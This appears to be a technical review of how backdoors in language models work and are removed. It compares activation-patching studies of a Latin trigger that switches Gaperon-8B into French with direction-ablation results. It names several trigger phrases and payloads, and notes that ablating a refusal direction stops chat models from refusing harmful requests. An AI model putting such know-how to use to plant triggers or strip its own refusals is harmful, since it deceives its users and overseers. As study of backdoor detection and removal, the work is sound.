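# How a backdoor spread over many attention heads can be suppressed by removing one direction

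## Two findings about backdoors that seem to conflict

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a language model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a nonsense word, a fixed phrase or a line such as "Current year: 2024" at the top of the prompt. The payload is the output the attacker wants the trigger to produce, such as a stock insult, a refusal or a switch to another language. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and can pass standard safety tests. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses this property in the best-known planted backdoors, the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024).

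The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compute it as

$$\text{ASR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of triggered responses that match the payload}}{\text{number of triggered prompts}}$$

and, for most of their backdoors, look for a match by searching the response for keywords. Where the payload is "You are stupid!", the word "stupid" anywhere in the response is enough. ASR therefore counts payloads and nothing else. A model that met every triggered prompt with gibberish would have an ASR of zero, and so would a model that answered as if the trigger were not there.

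Gaperon-8B, a publicly released language model, has a harmless backdoor that its makers planted during pre-training. When a certain three-word Latin phrase follows an English text, the model continues in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that many attention heads across several early layers contribute to the switch, each accounting for only a small part of it. Kim and colleagues trained backdoors into Gemma and Qwen models, with the nonsense word "BadMagic" as one of the triggers, and concluded that a single direction in a model's internal vectors largely captures a backdoor. Editing the weights against that direction mostly stops the backdoor's payload.

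If both findings held for one model, a Latin phrase would switch it from English to French, no single attention head would account for the switch, and removing one direction out of several thousand dimensions would stop it. This example is hypothetical, because the two groups studied different models with different backdoors. The findings seem to conflict because a mechanism with so many parts looks as if it should survive the loss of one direction.

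### How the parts of a transformer add up

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens and keeps one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. In Gaperon-8B it has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. It starts as the embedding of the token, and each layer then adds to it twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (the feed-forward block):

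$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_k a_{\ell,k} + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,k}$ is the output of attention head $k$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP. Each component only adds to the stream, so a later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

Written out over all layers, the final vector is the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP. A last matrix turns this vector into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. That step is linear, so the logits are a sum of contributions from the components too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. (A normalisation step rescales the vector on the way, which makes the split exact only if one holds the scaling factor fixed.)

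Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head weights the vectors at the current and earlier positions, sums them, multiplies the sum by a matrix and adds the result at the current position. The Latin trigger is nine tokens long, and the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so heads have to bring the evidence of the earlier trigger tokens there. An MLP works on one position at a time. It compares the vector with a large set of learned patterns, applies a non-linear function to the strength of each match, and adds an output vector for each pattern in proportion to the result. The non-linearity lets an MLP respond to a combination of signals in a way that it would not respond to any of them alone.

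A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the logits, or indirectly, by changing the inputs to later components. A circuit consists of the components that carry out a behaviour and the connections between them.

### Activation patching

The finding about many heads comes from activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. It needs two versions of the same prompt, one with the real trigger and one with the trigger destroyed. Papers usually call the run in which the behaviour occurs the "clean" run. This is confusing for a backdoor, because the "clean" run is the one with the trigger, so "intact" is the better word.

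The restoring form goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the prompt with the real trigger and save the output of every component. This is the intact run, and French comes out.
2. Run the model on the prompt with the trigger destroyed. This is the corrupted run, and English comes out.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at one chosen component insert the output saved from the intact run. Everything after that component recomputes from the changed vector.
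4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards French, and repeat for the next component.

Kulumba and colleagues measure the output by a logit difference, LD: the mean logit over a set of French indicator tokens minus the mean over a set of English ones, at the last position. The effect of a component is then its percentage recovery:

$$\text{Recovery}(\%) = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{intact}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100$$

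Suppose, for illustration, that LD is 5 in the intact run and −1 in the corrupted run. If restoring one head raises LD from −1 to 0.2, that head recovers 1.2 of the 6-point gap, or 20%.

The corrupting form starts from the intact run, replaces one component's output with its value from the corrupted run, and measures how much of the French disappears. Kulumba and colleagues score this as mitigation, which is 100% minus the recovery. If corrupting one head lowers LD from 5 to 3.8, the recovery is 80% and the mitigation is 20%. A mitigation of 100% means LD has fallen to its level in the corrupted run.

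*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two forms test different things. Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Suppose the French behaviour needs both head A and head B. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B still carries the corrupted value, while corrupting either head breaks the behaviour. Now suppose either head is enough. Restoring one brings the behaviour back, while corrupting one changes nothing, because the other is still intact. This second case occurs in real models, some of which have backup heads that contribute little until the usual heads fail.

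So a low score for every single head is weaker evidence than it looks. The heads may each add a small amount to a common total. When patching restores activations, the heads may also work only in combination, so that none has much effect alone. When patching corrupts activations, the other heads may make up for the corrupted one. The percentages are also not shares of a fixed total, because a component in a late layer depends on the output of earlier layers, and restoring it partly restores their contribution too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the restored value may not fit the corrupted activations around it, and that the behaviour may depend on a subspace that no single activation vector captures. For such reasons, the book recommends supplementing patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states.

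The results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the trigger. One common method replaces the trigger's embeddings with random noise or adds noise to them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against this because noise can put the model into internal states unlike any that real text produces. They prefer to swap in similar tokens. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, did so for the Gaperon models, using ten fake Latin triggers per target language that matched the real one's token count word by word. Their comparison therefore separates the effect of the real trigger from the effect of any unusual Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues used noise by default and repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. If the corrupted run produces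 garbage instead of English, $LD_{\text{corrupted}}$ changes, and so does every percentage calculated from it.

### A direction, and three operations on it

Patching treats the residual stream vector $h$ as a sum of component outputs. We can also split $h$ into parts along different directions. For a unit vector $r$, the dot product $r^\top h$ measures how much of $h$ lies along $r$. Because $h$ is a sum, this is the total of what all the components have written along $r$.

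The usual way to find a direction for a backdoor is to take the mean activation on triggered inputs, $\mu_t$, subtract the mean on ordinary inputs, $\mu_o$, and scale the result to length one:

$$r = \frac{\mu_t - \mu_o}{\lVert \mu_t - \mu_o \rVert}$$

This difference-in-means direction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets, so the choice of token positions matters. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the trigger but has not started generating the response. Kim and colleagues instead average over the tokens of the response. With their insult backdoor, the triggered response is the payload itself, so the direction may reflect generating the payload as well as detecting the trigger. They avoid this with the backdoor whose payload is a refusal by taking a response that the model gave without the trigger and averaging over that same response twice,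 once after the ordinary prompt and once after the triggered one. They also subtract from the difference its component along $\mu_o$, so that ordinary activations have, on average, no component along the final direction. Setting the component along that direction to zero therefore sets it to its ordinary average.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used difference-in-means, an established technique, to find a direction linked to refusal in chat models. Removing that direction, either from the activations or with a weight edit that the paper introduced, stops the models from refusing harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but the same operations carried over to backdoors.

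There are three such operations, and accounts of "removing a direction" often run them together. Direction ablation projects $r$ out of the activation:

$$h' = h - r\,(r^\top h)$$

The operation removes each vector's entire component along $r$, so the amount removed varies with the input, but every vector ends with exactly zero along $r$. Researchers commonly apply the operation at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, projects the same direction out at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write the component back after an ablation at one layer.

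Subtracting a fixed vector, $h' = h - \alpha r$, is steering with a negative coefficient. It moves every activation by the same amount $\alpha$, so it can overshoot. An activation that had only a small component along $r$ ends up with a negative one, which may be outside the range that occurred in training. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) distinguishes this kind of shift from projection. It adds a scaled vector to shift the activations on questions that the model answers, and projects the direction out on questions that the model refuses.

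Weight orthogonalisation changes the model in place of its activations. Each head and each MLP writes to the residual stream through an output matrix $W$, and the edit replaces that matrix with

$$W' = W - r\,r^\top W$$

Since $r$ has length one, $r^\top W' = r^\top W - r^\top W = 0$, so the component's output no longer has any part along $r$ for any input. Arditi and colleagues show that editing every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embeddings, along with any output biases, is equivalent to direction ablation at every layer and position.

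The table gives an invented example in which a triggered activation has 6 units along $r$ and an ordinary one has 1.

| Operation | Triggered (6 before) | Ordinary (1 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting a fixed vector, $\alpha = 5$ | 1 | −4 |
| Weight orthogonalisation, all writing matrices | 0 | 0 |
| Weight orthogonalisation, some matrices only | what the unedited matrices wrote | what the unedited matrices wrote |

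The last row is the practical case. Kim and colleagues edit only layers 12 to 34 by default, so anything the earlier layers write along the direction stays in the stream. Such an edit can suppress a payload without clearing the direction from the activations.

### Convergence or disruption

Two hypotheses would reconcile the finding about many heads with the finding about one direction.

According to the convergence hypothesis, the many components write to one shared direction that later layers depend on, so removing that direction removes the trigger's effect. In the Latin case, each head would add a little along $r$, and the later layers would switch to French when the total was large enough. Removing a single head would change little, because each supplies only a small part of the total. Removing $r$ would eliminate the whole total, and the model would respond as if the Latin phrase were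 not in the prompt.

According to the disruption hypothesis, removing the direction leaves the trigger signal in place and breaks only a later step that produces the payload. The heads would still assemble the signal, and it would still travel through the residual stream along other directions. The ablation would remove something the last stage needs to turn the signal into French, perhaps something it needs to produce any French. The payload would vanish, but the model's internal state would still differ depending on whether the trigger was present.

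Both hypotheses predict a low ASR after the direction is removed, so that result cannot distinguish them. The difference still matters to anyone editing a backdoored model. Kim and colleagues count removal as successful when the model answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent. Convergence would give a reason to expect that. Under disruption, the model might produce neither the payload nor a normal answer, and later training could in principle give the surviving signal a new route to the output.

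Mixtures are possible and may well be the usual case. Some heads could write to the shared direction while others carry evidence of the trigger along a different one, so that ablating the shared direction removes only most of the effect. A difference-in-means direction could itself combine the trigger signal with preparation of the payload, particularly when the averages include payload tokens. Ablating $r$ at every layer deletes what both the early heads and the late layers write along it, so this one intervention could remove a shared signal early in the network and also damage the production of the payload near the end.

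## How heads and MLPs across several layers assemble the trigger signal

Most of the evidence that many components jointly implement a backdoor comes from Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Godey and colleagues (2025) trained and released the models, using mostly English and French data. They planted the Latin trigger, which switches the output to French, and a separate trigger that switches it to German.

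Lasnier and colleagues print some of the training examples from which the models learned to switch languages. In one, a meeting notice lists in English the kinds of organisation it addresses, up to "foundations", and after the trigger the list continues in French with schools and libraries. The payload is therefore a change of language with no fixed wording, unlike the stock insult in one of Kim and colleagues' backdoors.

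Kulumba and colleagues report that the French trigger succeeds on 98.9% of prompts in the 8B model. Their German measurements were too noisy to interpret, and they estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training tokens. Lasnier and colleagues did get usable German results, but the head-level findings about how the signal forms concern the French trigger in the 8B model.

Kulumba and colleagues also reordered the trigger, which gives a first idea of what the heads have to compute. The trigger is three Latin words of three tokens each. When they rearranged the words but kept each word's tokens in order, four of the five new orders still worked about 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries removed almost all of the effect. The median logit difference (French minus English) was 5.5 with the real trigger, −0.5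 with the shuffled one and −0.7 with no trigger. So the model has to recognise each word exactly, but the order of the words matters little.

### Assembly in layers 3 to 7

To find the layers where the signal forms, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored the residual stream vector at the last position, one layer at a time. Restoring it at the earliest layers recovers almost nothing, because that position does not yet hold information about the earlier trigger tokens. Recovery then climbs in an S-shaped curve that is steepest at layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine trigger positions recovers about 100% from layer 0 onwards, so the information is present from the start and only has to reach the last position. The gradual climb suggests that heads in several layers each contribute part of the signal, since a single decisive head would have produced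 a jump at its own layer.

The head-by-head test supports this. Kulumba and colleagues separately restored the output of each of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6 (32 per layer). The strongest heads, around head 24 in layer 5 (L5H24), each recovered 2–3% of the logit difference. The top ten together accounted for 20–25%, which looks like the sum of ten separate measurements, since ten heads at 2–3% each would give about that. With the shuffled trigger, all 128 effects were close to zero, so these heads do more than register that certain Latin tokens are present.

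Their attention patterns are consistent with this. With the real trigger, attention from the last position concentrates on the later trigger tokens, with peak weights of about 0.10 to 0.12, while with the shuffled trigger it spreads thinly with no clear pattern. Kulumba and colleagues propose that some heads combine the tokens of each word, and that others then add the three word representations together at the last position. Addition gives the same total in any order, which would explain why word order matters so little. This is plausible, but they did not identify a head that handles one particular word. They tentatively suggest that the full reversal gives a weak result because it puts the words at positions the later heads are not tuned to.

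The test behind the 3% figure covered only 128 of Gaperon-8B's 1,024 heads, which limits what we can conclude from it. It left out layer 7, which Kulumba and colleagues count as part of the assembly range, and layers 0 and 17, which stood out when they blocked attention to the trigger tokens layer by layer. The 75–80% that the top ten heads do not account for could come from weaker heads in the same layers, from heads outside the search, or from combinations that no single-head test can detect.

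The other limitation is the noise. When Kulumba and colleagues repeated measurements with common English words instead, the results agreed closely with the originals at layers 7, 15 and 31 but not at layer 3, where restoring the last position recovered 1% under noise and 47% with real words. They attribute the difference to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which cannot build on the signal restored at layer 3 while they are reading noise from the trigger positions. The same problem should affect a single restored head, because the heads after it would still be attending to noise. They ran the head-by-head test only under noise, so the individual effects may be larger than 3% in a model that is otherwise processing normal text.

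The role of the MLPs in the assembly is less clear. When Kulumba and colleagues restored each MLP's output at the last position, every MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 had a negative effect, between −5% and −20%. They attribute the negative effects to inserting one intact output among corrupted ones, and conclude that no MLP in this range helps build the signal. The final MLP, in layer 31, recovers about 62%, but it comes long after the assembly. Because the test covers only the last position, it would miss an MLP that helped combine the three tokens of the first Latin word several positions earlier, before any head had copied the result forward.

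### Why another study of the same model points to late heads

Lasnier and colleagues also patched attention heads in Gaperon-8B. The heads that stood out, L27H17, L30H0 and L30H2, are close to the output, which at first seems to contradict a signal that forms in layers 3 to 7.

They took 1,000 English passages, cut each into a context and a continuation, and had another language model translate both parts. The intact input was an English context followed by the real trigger, and the corrupted input had one of their fake Latin triggers instead. For each head, they computed the mean output over the real-trigger inputs, inserted this mean into the corrupted run, and measured how much the log-probability of the first French token of the continuation rose. Averaging removes what is specific to one passage, such as the expected next word, and keeps what the head contributes whenever the trigger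 is present.

| | Kulumba and colleagues | Lasnier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | Noise in place of the trigger | A fake Latin trigger |
| Inserted output | The head's own output on the same prompt | The head's mean output over all real-trigger prompts |
| Measure | French-minus-English logit difference | Log-probability of the first French token |
| Heads tested singly in the 8B model | 128, in layers 3–6 | All layers |
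| Strongest heads | L5H24 and its neighbours | L27H17, L30H0, L30H2 |

Much of the difference comes from which layers were searched. L27H17 could not appear in a test that stopped at layer 6. Lasnier and colleagues' search included the early heads but did not rank them among the top, as expected if each has only a small effect.

Late heads should also score higher than early heads in the same circuit, because restoring a late component partly restores what the earlier ones contributed. Ten early heads could each score 2% and one late head 20% even if the late head only passed on their combined signal. A high score for a late head is therefore not evidence that it detects the trigger.

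Lasnier and colleagues restored the residual stream at each trigger token and each layer, and found that trigger information forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, across both triggers and all three model sizes. In the 8B model it forms between 7.5% and 12.5%, or roughly layers 2 to 4. This is slightly earlier than the steepest part of Kulumba and colleagues' curve, and it agrees with the 47% recovery at layer 3 that they found with real words. Both comparisons that use real tokens suggest that noise makes the signal appear to form later than it does. The exception to this early pattern is the German trigger in the 1B model, where the signal first forms at an intermediate token and reaches the last one only around layer 12.

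Kulumba and colleagues also restored the attention output of whole layers throughout the network. Layer 17 stood out, with a recovery of 22%, but they do not single out layers 27 and 30. This discrepancy between the two studies may come from the difference in measure, since the log-probability of one French token can respond differently from an average over a set of indicator tokens. It may also come from the difference between noise and fake triggers. No one has varied these choices one at a time. The two studies do agree on layer 17, because L17H26 is among the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found active for both the French and the German trigger.

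Their main interest was in whether the trigger uses heads that the model already had for choosing a language. To find those heads they left out the trigger and compared a French context with an English one, both followed by the same French continuation. They then took the ten strongest heads from each test and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

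$$J = \frac{|H_{\text{trigger}} \cap H_{\text{language}}|}{|H_{\text{trigger}} \cup H_{\text{language}}|}$$

The reported index ranges from 0.18 to 0.43 across languages and model sizes. With ten heads in each set, this corresponds to between three shared heads (3/17) and six (6/14). For the 8B model, the index is 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, or five and six shared heads. The expected index for two random sets of ten is below 0.01. The models mostly depend on the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are a normal part of how the models handle languages.

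Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger hijacks the existing language circuit. Their evidence is convincing for the late part of the network, but both tests end with the model producing French, so heads near the output that help produce French would rank highly in both, whatever prompted the switch. The overlap in top-ranked heads is weaker evidence about the early heads that recognise the Latin words, because hardly any of those rank in the top ten.

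Another way to look for a backdoor's components is to compare a poisoned model with a clean one. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention deviated in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes the trigger's circuitry with other structural changes from the poisoning. Training on poisoned data changes weights throughout a model, so a head may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Comparing real and fake triggers in a single poisoned model keeps the weights the same and changes only the input. The deviation found in Qwen's later layers therefore does not establish where the trigger signal forms.

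### Backdoors that seem to depend on fewer parts

Several studies of backdoors added by fine-tuning have found components that matter much more than any early head in Gaperon. In the oldest, these were MLPs. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters, to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase. They replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Their ASR, the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the output, was only 0.29 before any replacement. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 (counting from 1) lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing an attention layer usually made little difference, while replacing modules in layer 1 made the model incoherent.

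Even here, more than one module contributed to the effect. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 separately lowered the ASR by 0.13 and 0.16. Replacing both left it at 0.12, whereas independent effects would have brought it to zero. Lamparth and Reuel also found that the backdoor's location depends on the training. Freezing any one of the MLPs in layers 2, 13, 16 and 22 during the poisoned fine-tuning made the resulting backdoor about half as strong. Their results come from a weak backdoor in a small model and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that early MLPs can be important. The Gaperon measurements cover this part of the assembly least well.

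In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects for single attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answer with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2024". To ablate a head, they made it attend equally to all earlier positions, so it still passed on information but no longer selectively. In the layers they identify as critical, ablating one head lowered ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%. That range includes results for two more backdoors that they added as part of a defence. Before they added these, the drops for the original trigger ranged from 39.8% to 43.2%.

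That last range is oddly narrow. Every head tested has nearly the same effect, whereas if one head in the layer were decisive, ablating it should cause a large drop and ablating the others should cause little. The result was even more extreme in a second model, which other researchers had poisoned through its human-feedback training. In each of layers 5 and 11, ablating a single head lowered ASR by 97% on average across the layer's heads, compared with 19% to 28% in layers 4, 6 and 7. These results suggest either that the mechanism needs almost every head in a critical layer, or that the ablation disrupts the layer as a whole.

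Lin and colleagues' scoring of the second model is some evidence against general damage. They count an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase, so gibberish would count as a success, and a 97% drop means that refusals came back. The "Aha" backdoor doesn't provide this evidence, because any damage that prevents the word "Aha" lowers its ASR. Lin and colleagues report the drops without matching accuracy on ordinary prompts, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

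These large drops are also compatible with small effects like those in Gaperon, because the two groups ran opposite tests. Kulumba and colleagues restored single heads in a corrupted run, while Lin and colleagues disabled single heads in an intact one. A mechanism that needs all of its heads at once would produce both results. Without the same test on both models, the difference between "3% per head" and "40% per head" doesn't show that one backdoor is more concentrated than the other.

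After Lin and colleagues trained two more backdoors into the Qwen model, the original trigger's critical layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4. Ablating a single head in layer 4 then reduced that trigger's success by 93.6% on average. Further training can evidently reroute a trigger through a different part of the network and make it more dependent on that part.

All of these studies changed one or two components at a time. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for the whole set at once. They attached an on-off switch to each output of every weight matrix in the attention layers and MLPs, calling each output a neuron, and used gradient descent to set the switches. They trained one set of switches to turn off as few neurons as possible while making the model answer normally with and without the trigger. They trained another set to keep only a small circuit that produces the payload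 only on triggered prompts.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that makes it refuse whenever the prompt opens with "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". Turning off 0.42% of the neurons lowered ASR from 100% to zero on prompts like those used for training, and to 0.4% on prompts from another dataset. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. For five other combinations of model and backdoor, they turned off just 0.08% to 0.18% of the neurons, but this did not always suppress the backdoor as well. When the trigger was a poetic style and the payload a wrong label, Llama's ASR was still 30.1% on the other dataset.

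The backdoor looks more distributed when the switches apply to whole attention heads. Yu and colleagues had to turn off 3.61% of the heads, or 37 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, and ASR was still 6.6% on familiar prompts and 14.4% on others. This suggests that no single head is decisive. The share of neurons they had to turn off may be much smaller simply because switching off neurons can remove the relevant part of a head or an MLP and leave the rest.

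Yu and colleagues equate the neurons they removed with their separate circuit, which produces the payload by itself, but their figures do not fit this. In Llama, the circuit contains about 1.7% of all neurons, four times as many as they removed. Its overlap with the model that remains after the removal is also 1.7%. If all these percentages refer to the same neurons, nearly the whole circuit is still in place when the payload has gone. The removed neurons would then be a small set that the backdoor depends on in the full model, and would be weak evidence of how many components normally carry the signal. The search tends to find such bottlenecks because its objective rewards turning off as little as possible.

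It can also fail in a way that ASR alone does not show. When Yu and colleagues left out the technique that keeps the switches strictly on or off during training, ASR again fell to zero, but so did accuracy on GSM8K, because the model had stopped working altogether.

### How redundancy and self-repair shrink single-head effects

Redundancy can hide a head's importance from both forms of patching. Suppose ten heads each add one unit to a signal, and the later layers switch to French once the total reaches six. Disabling one head leaves nine units, so the output is still French. If one head is restored in a corrupted run, the total is only one unit and the output stays English. Every head therefore scores zero on both tests, even though disabling any five would prevent the switch. Real networks rarely have such a sharp threshold, but a softer one would also shrink the scores.

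In this example the spare capacity exists before the ablation. In self-repair, later components change their output in response to an ablation and partly compensate for it. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head B adds nothing while A is active. When a researcher disables A, B starts to add 2, so the logit difference falls by only 1, a third of what A contributed. Researchers can detect self-repair by calculating what A adds directly to the logit difference and comparing it with the total change after the ablation. If the total change is smaller, later components have compensated.

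Self-repair mainly affects tests that disable a component in an otherwise intact run, where backup components can still get information about the trigger. The effects of 3% or less in Gaperon come from restoring heads in a corrupted run, which lacks that information, so self-repair is not an obvious explanation for them.

The best evidence of redundancy in Gaperon comes from another experiment, in which Lasnier and colleagues disabled the heads shared by the trigger and ordinary language processing. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and used disabling the same number of random heads as a baseline. For German, perplexity rose by about 0.2 to 50 more than the baseline, depending on the model. For French, it hardly changed in the 8B and 24B models, both after a trigger and after an ordinary French context. They suggest that the large amount of French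 in the training data gave the models redundant pathways, which compensate for the missing heads.

This is a reasonable guess, but the measure may also be insensitive to the switch. Perplexity covers the whole continuation, and from the second word onwards the model already has French words in its context, so it could continue in French without the trigger. The same is true of German, where the heads did matter, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A model with little German may depend on these heads for every German word, while one with a lot of French may need them only for the switch. Counting how often the model still begins in French after the trigger would be a more direct test.

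Layer 17 may be another case of self-repair. Restoring its attention output recovers 22% of the logit difference on average, but when Kulumba and colleagues set the same output to zero, the trigger's effect did not fall sufficiently. This pattern is typical of a component that others can replace. Kulumba and colleagues call the layer's role unclear but prefer another explanation, that it matters for some prompts and not for others. The large spread between prompts (a standard deviation of 15 percentage points) supports this explanation. Neither they nor Lasnier and colleagues compared direct and total effects, so self-repair in these models is still a conjecture.

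### What "distributed" means in these studies

For the early layers of Gaperon-8B, "distributed" means only that, under noise, no single head in layers 3 to 6 restores more than about 3% of the switch to French. The mechanism can still involve a small share of the model's heads. Kulumba and colleagues describe about ten composition heads, and even the 37 heads in Yu and colleagues' search are less than 5% of the model's heads.

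The word also leaves open whether the mechanism is robust. Thirty heads might form a chain that breaks if any one of them fails, or any ten of them might be enough. Restoring one head at a time could give low scores in both cases. Telling them apart would require disabling the early heads in groups and measuring how the loss grows with group size. If the heads' effects simply add up, disabling ten should cause about ten times as much loss as disabling one. If there is spare capacity, disabling the first few should cause almost no loss, and disabling more should eventually cause a lot.

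The number of heads involved doesn't determine how many directions they write along. Lasnier and colleagues call trigger processing "low-dimensional", meaning that few heads stand out. But a single head in Gaperon-8B can write along up to 128 independent directions in the residual stream, and thirty heads can all write along the same one. Testing whether the early heads share a direction would require calculating how much of each head's output $a_{\ell,k}$ on triggered prompts lies along a candidate direction, $r^\top a_{\ell,k}$. Neither group did this for the early heads. Lasnier and colleagues did compare directions for one late head, L27H17. Its mean output after the French trigger and its mean output after an ordinary French context have a cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

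## Why removing one direction can cancel the output of many heads

Take a prompt with the real trigger and the same prompt with a fake trigger of equal length. At one layer and one token position, subtract the second residual stream vector from the first. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so the difference is a sum too:

$$\Delta h = \sum_k \Delta c_k$$

Here $\Delta c_k$ is the change that the trigger makes in the output of component $k$, and the sum runs over every head and MLP up to the chosen layer. (If the two prompts have different tokens at that position, the change in the embedding is one more term.)

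Disabling head $j$, by giving it the output it has without the trigger, deletes one term from the sum. Projecting out a direction $r$ changes all of them:

$$(I - r r^\top)\,\Delta h = \sum_k \left(\Delta c_k - r\,r^\top \Delta c_k\right)$$

If thirty heads each add one unit along $r$, disabling one head leaves 29 units, while projecting out $r$ leaves none. Effects of a few per cent per head, as in Gaperon, are therefore compatible with a single direction carrying the whole signal.

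Disabling a head may also change what components downstream of it contribute, in which case it does not delete exactly one term. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured this downstream response in four chat models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. When Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, 68 of 81 downstream units changed their contribution roughly in proportion, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. They conclude that apparent self-repair is a fixed coupling that is already active in the intact model and whose effect weakens as the signal weakens. If backdoors behave similarly, disabling one of thirty heads would produce about a thirtieth of this response, while the projection would produce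 all of it because it removes the whole signal.

### The mean shift always lies along one direction

It is tempting to conclude from a successful ablation that the heads all write along $r$. This does not follow when $r$ is the difference-in-means direction. Averaged over prompts, the trigger's effect is

$$\delta = \mu_t - \mu_o = \sum_k \overline{\Delta c_k}$$

where the bar denotes the mean change in each component. Since $r = \delta / \lVert\delta\rVert$,

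$$(I - r r^\top)\,\delta = \delta - r\,(r^\top \delta) = \delta - r\,\lVert\delta\rVert = 0$$

The projection removes the whole mean shift regardless of how the heads behave. Even if thirty heads write along thirty perpendicular directions, their outputs add up to a single vector, and $r$ is defined to point along it. The same method would remove the mean difference between any two sets of prompts, such as questions about cats and questions about dogs.

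*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a model's activations, proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at telling two classes apart if and only if the classes have equal means. This holds for classifiers scored with a convex loss, which includes the usual ones. Projecting out the difference-in-means direction $\delta$ makes the means equal, so it removes everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the trigger. In the post *diff in means*, EleutherAI proves that, before the edit, any linear classifier that beats a constant guess must have a positive dot product with $\delta$. Every such classifier therefore depends at least partly on the component that the projection removes, whatever directions the individual heads use.

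The argument is exact only at the layer and token positions where the researcher computed the means. At another layer, the mean shift may point in a different direction, and projecting out $r$ removes only the part of the shift along $r$. The argument is also inexact for Kim and colleagues' direction, because their correction for the ordinary mean turns that direction slightly away from $\delta$.

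A successful ablation is still informative, because a model processes individual prompts, not averages. The shift on prompt $i$ is $\delta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\delta$ is the mean shift and $\varepsilon_i$ is that prompt's deviation from it, and the projection leaves $(I - rr^\top)\varepsilon_i$. If the payload disappears on prompts that the researcher did not use to find $r$, this remainder is evidently not enough to produce it. This suggests that the part of the shift that produces the payload is fairly consistent across prompts, and that later layers depend on it. The rest of the shift could still be large but unused by later layers.

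*From Behavior to Mechanism*, which studies derailed responses rather than backdoors, fits the direction separately on two halves of the items. The two resulting directions have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the mean shift is fairly stable. As a control, the paper also projects out a random direction. This changed the text of 42 of 50 completions in one half and 44 of 50 in the other but preserved the behaviour, whereas projecting out the fitted direction left only 9 derailed responses in one half and 5 in the other. The control shows that removing just any direction is not enough. It doesn't show whether the components that write the signal are aligned, because the mean-shift argument applies to the fitted direction whether or not they are.

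### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has four entries and three heads respond to the trigger. They write (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,0), which are perpendicular to one another. A later component, the reader, adds up the first three entries and fires when the total exceeds 1.5. The stream is zero without the trigger, so the mean shift is (1,1,1,0) and the difference-in-means direction is $r = (1,1,1,0)/\sqrt{3}$.

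| Intervention | Vector at the reader | Sum | Reader fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,1,1,0) | 3 | Yes |
| Disable the first head | (0,1,1,0) | 2 | Yes |
| Restore only the first head in a corrupted run | (1,0,0,0) | 1 | No |
| Project out $r$ | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | No |

This example reproduces both findings about backdoors. Neither form of single-head patching changes whether the reader fires. Removing one direction stops it completely, even though no two of the heads share a direction.

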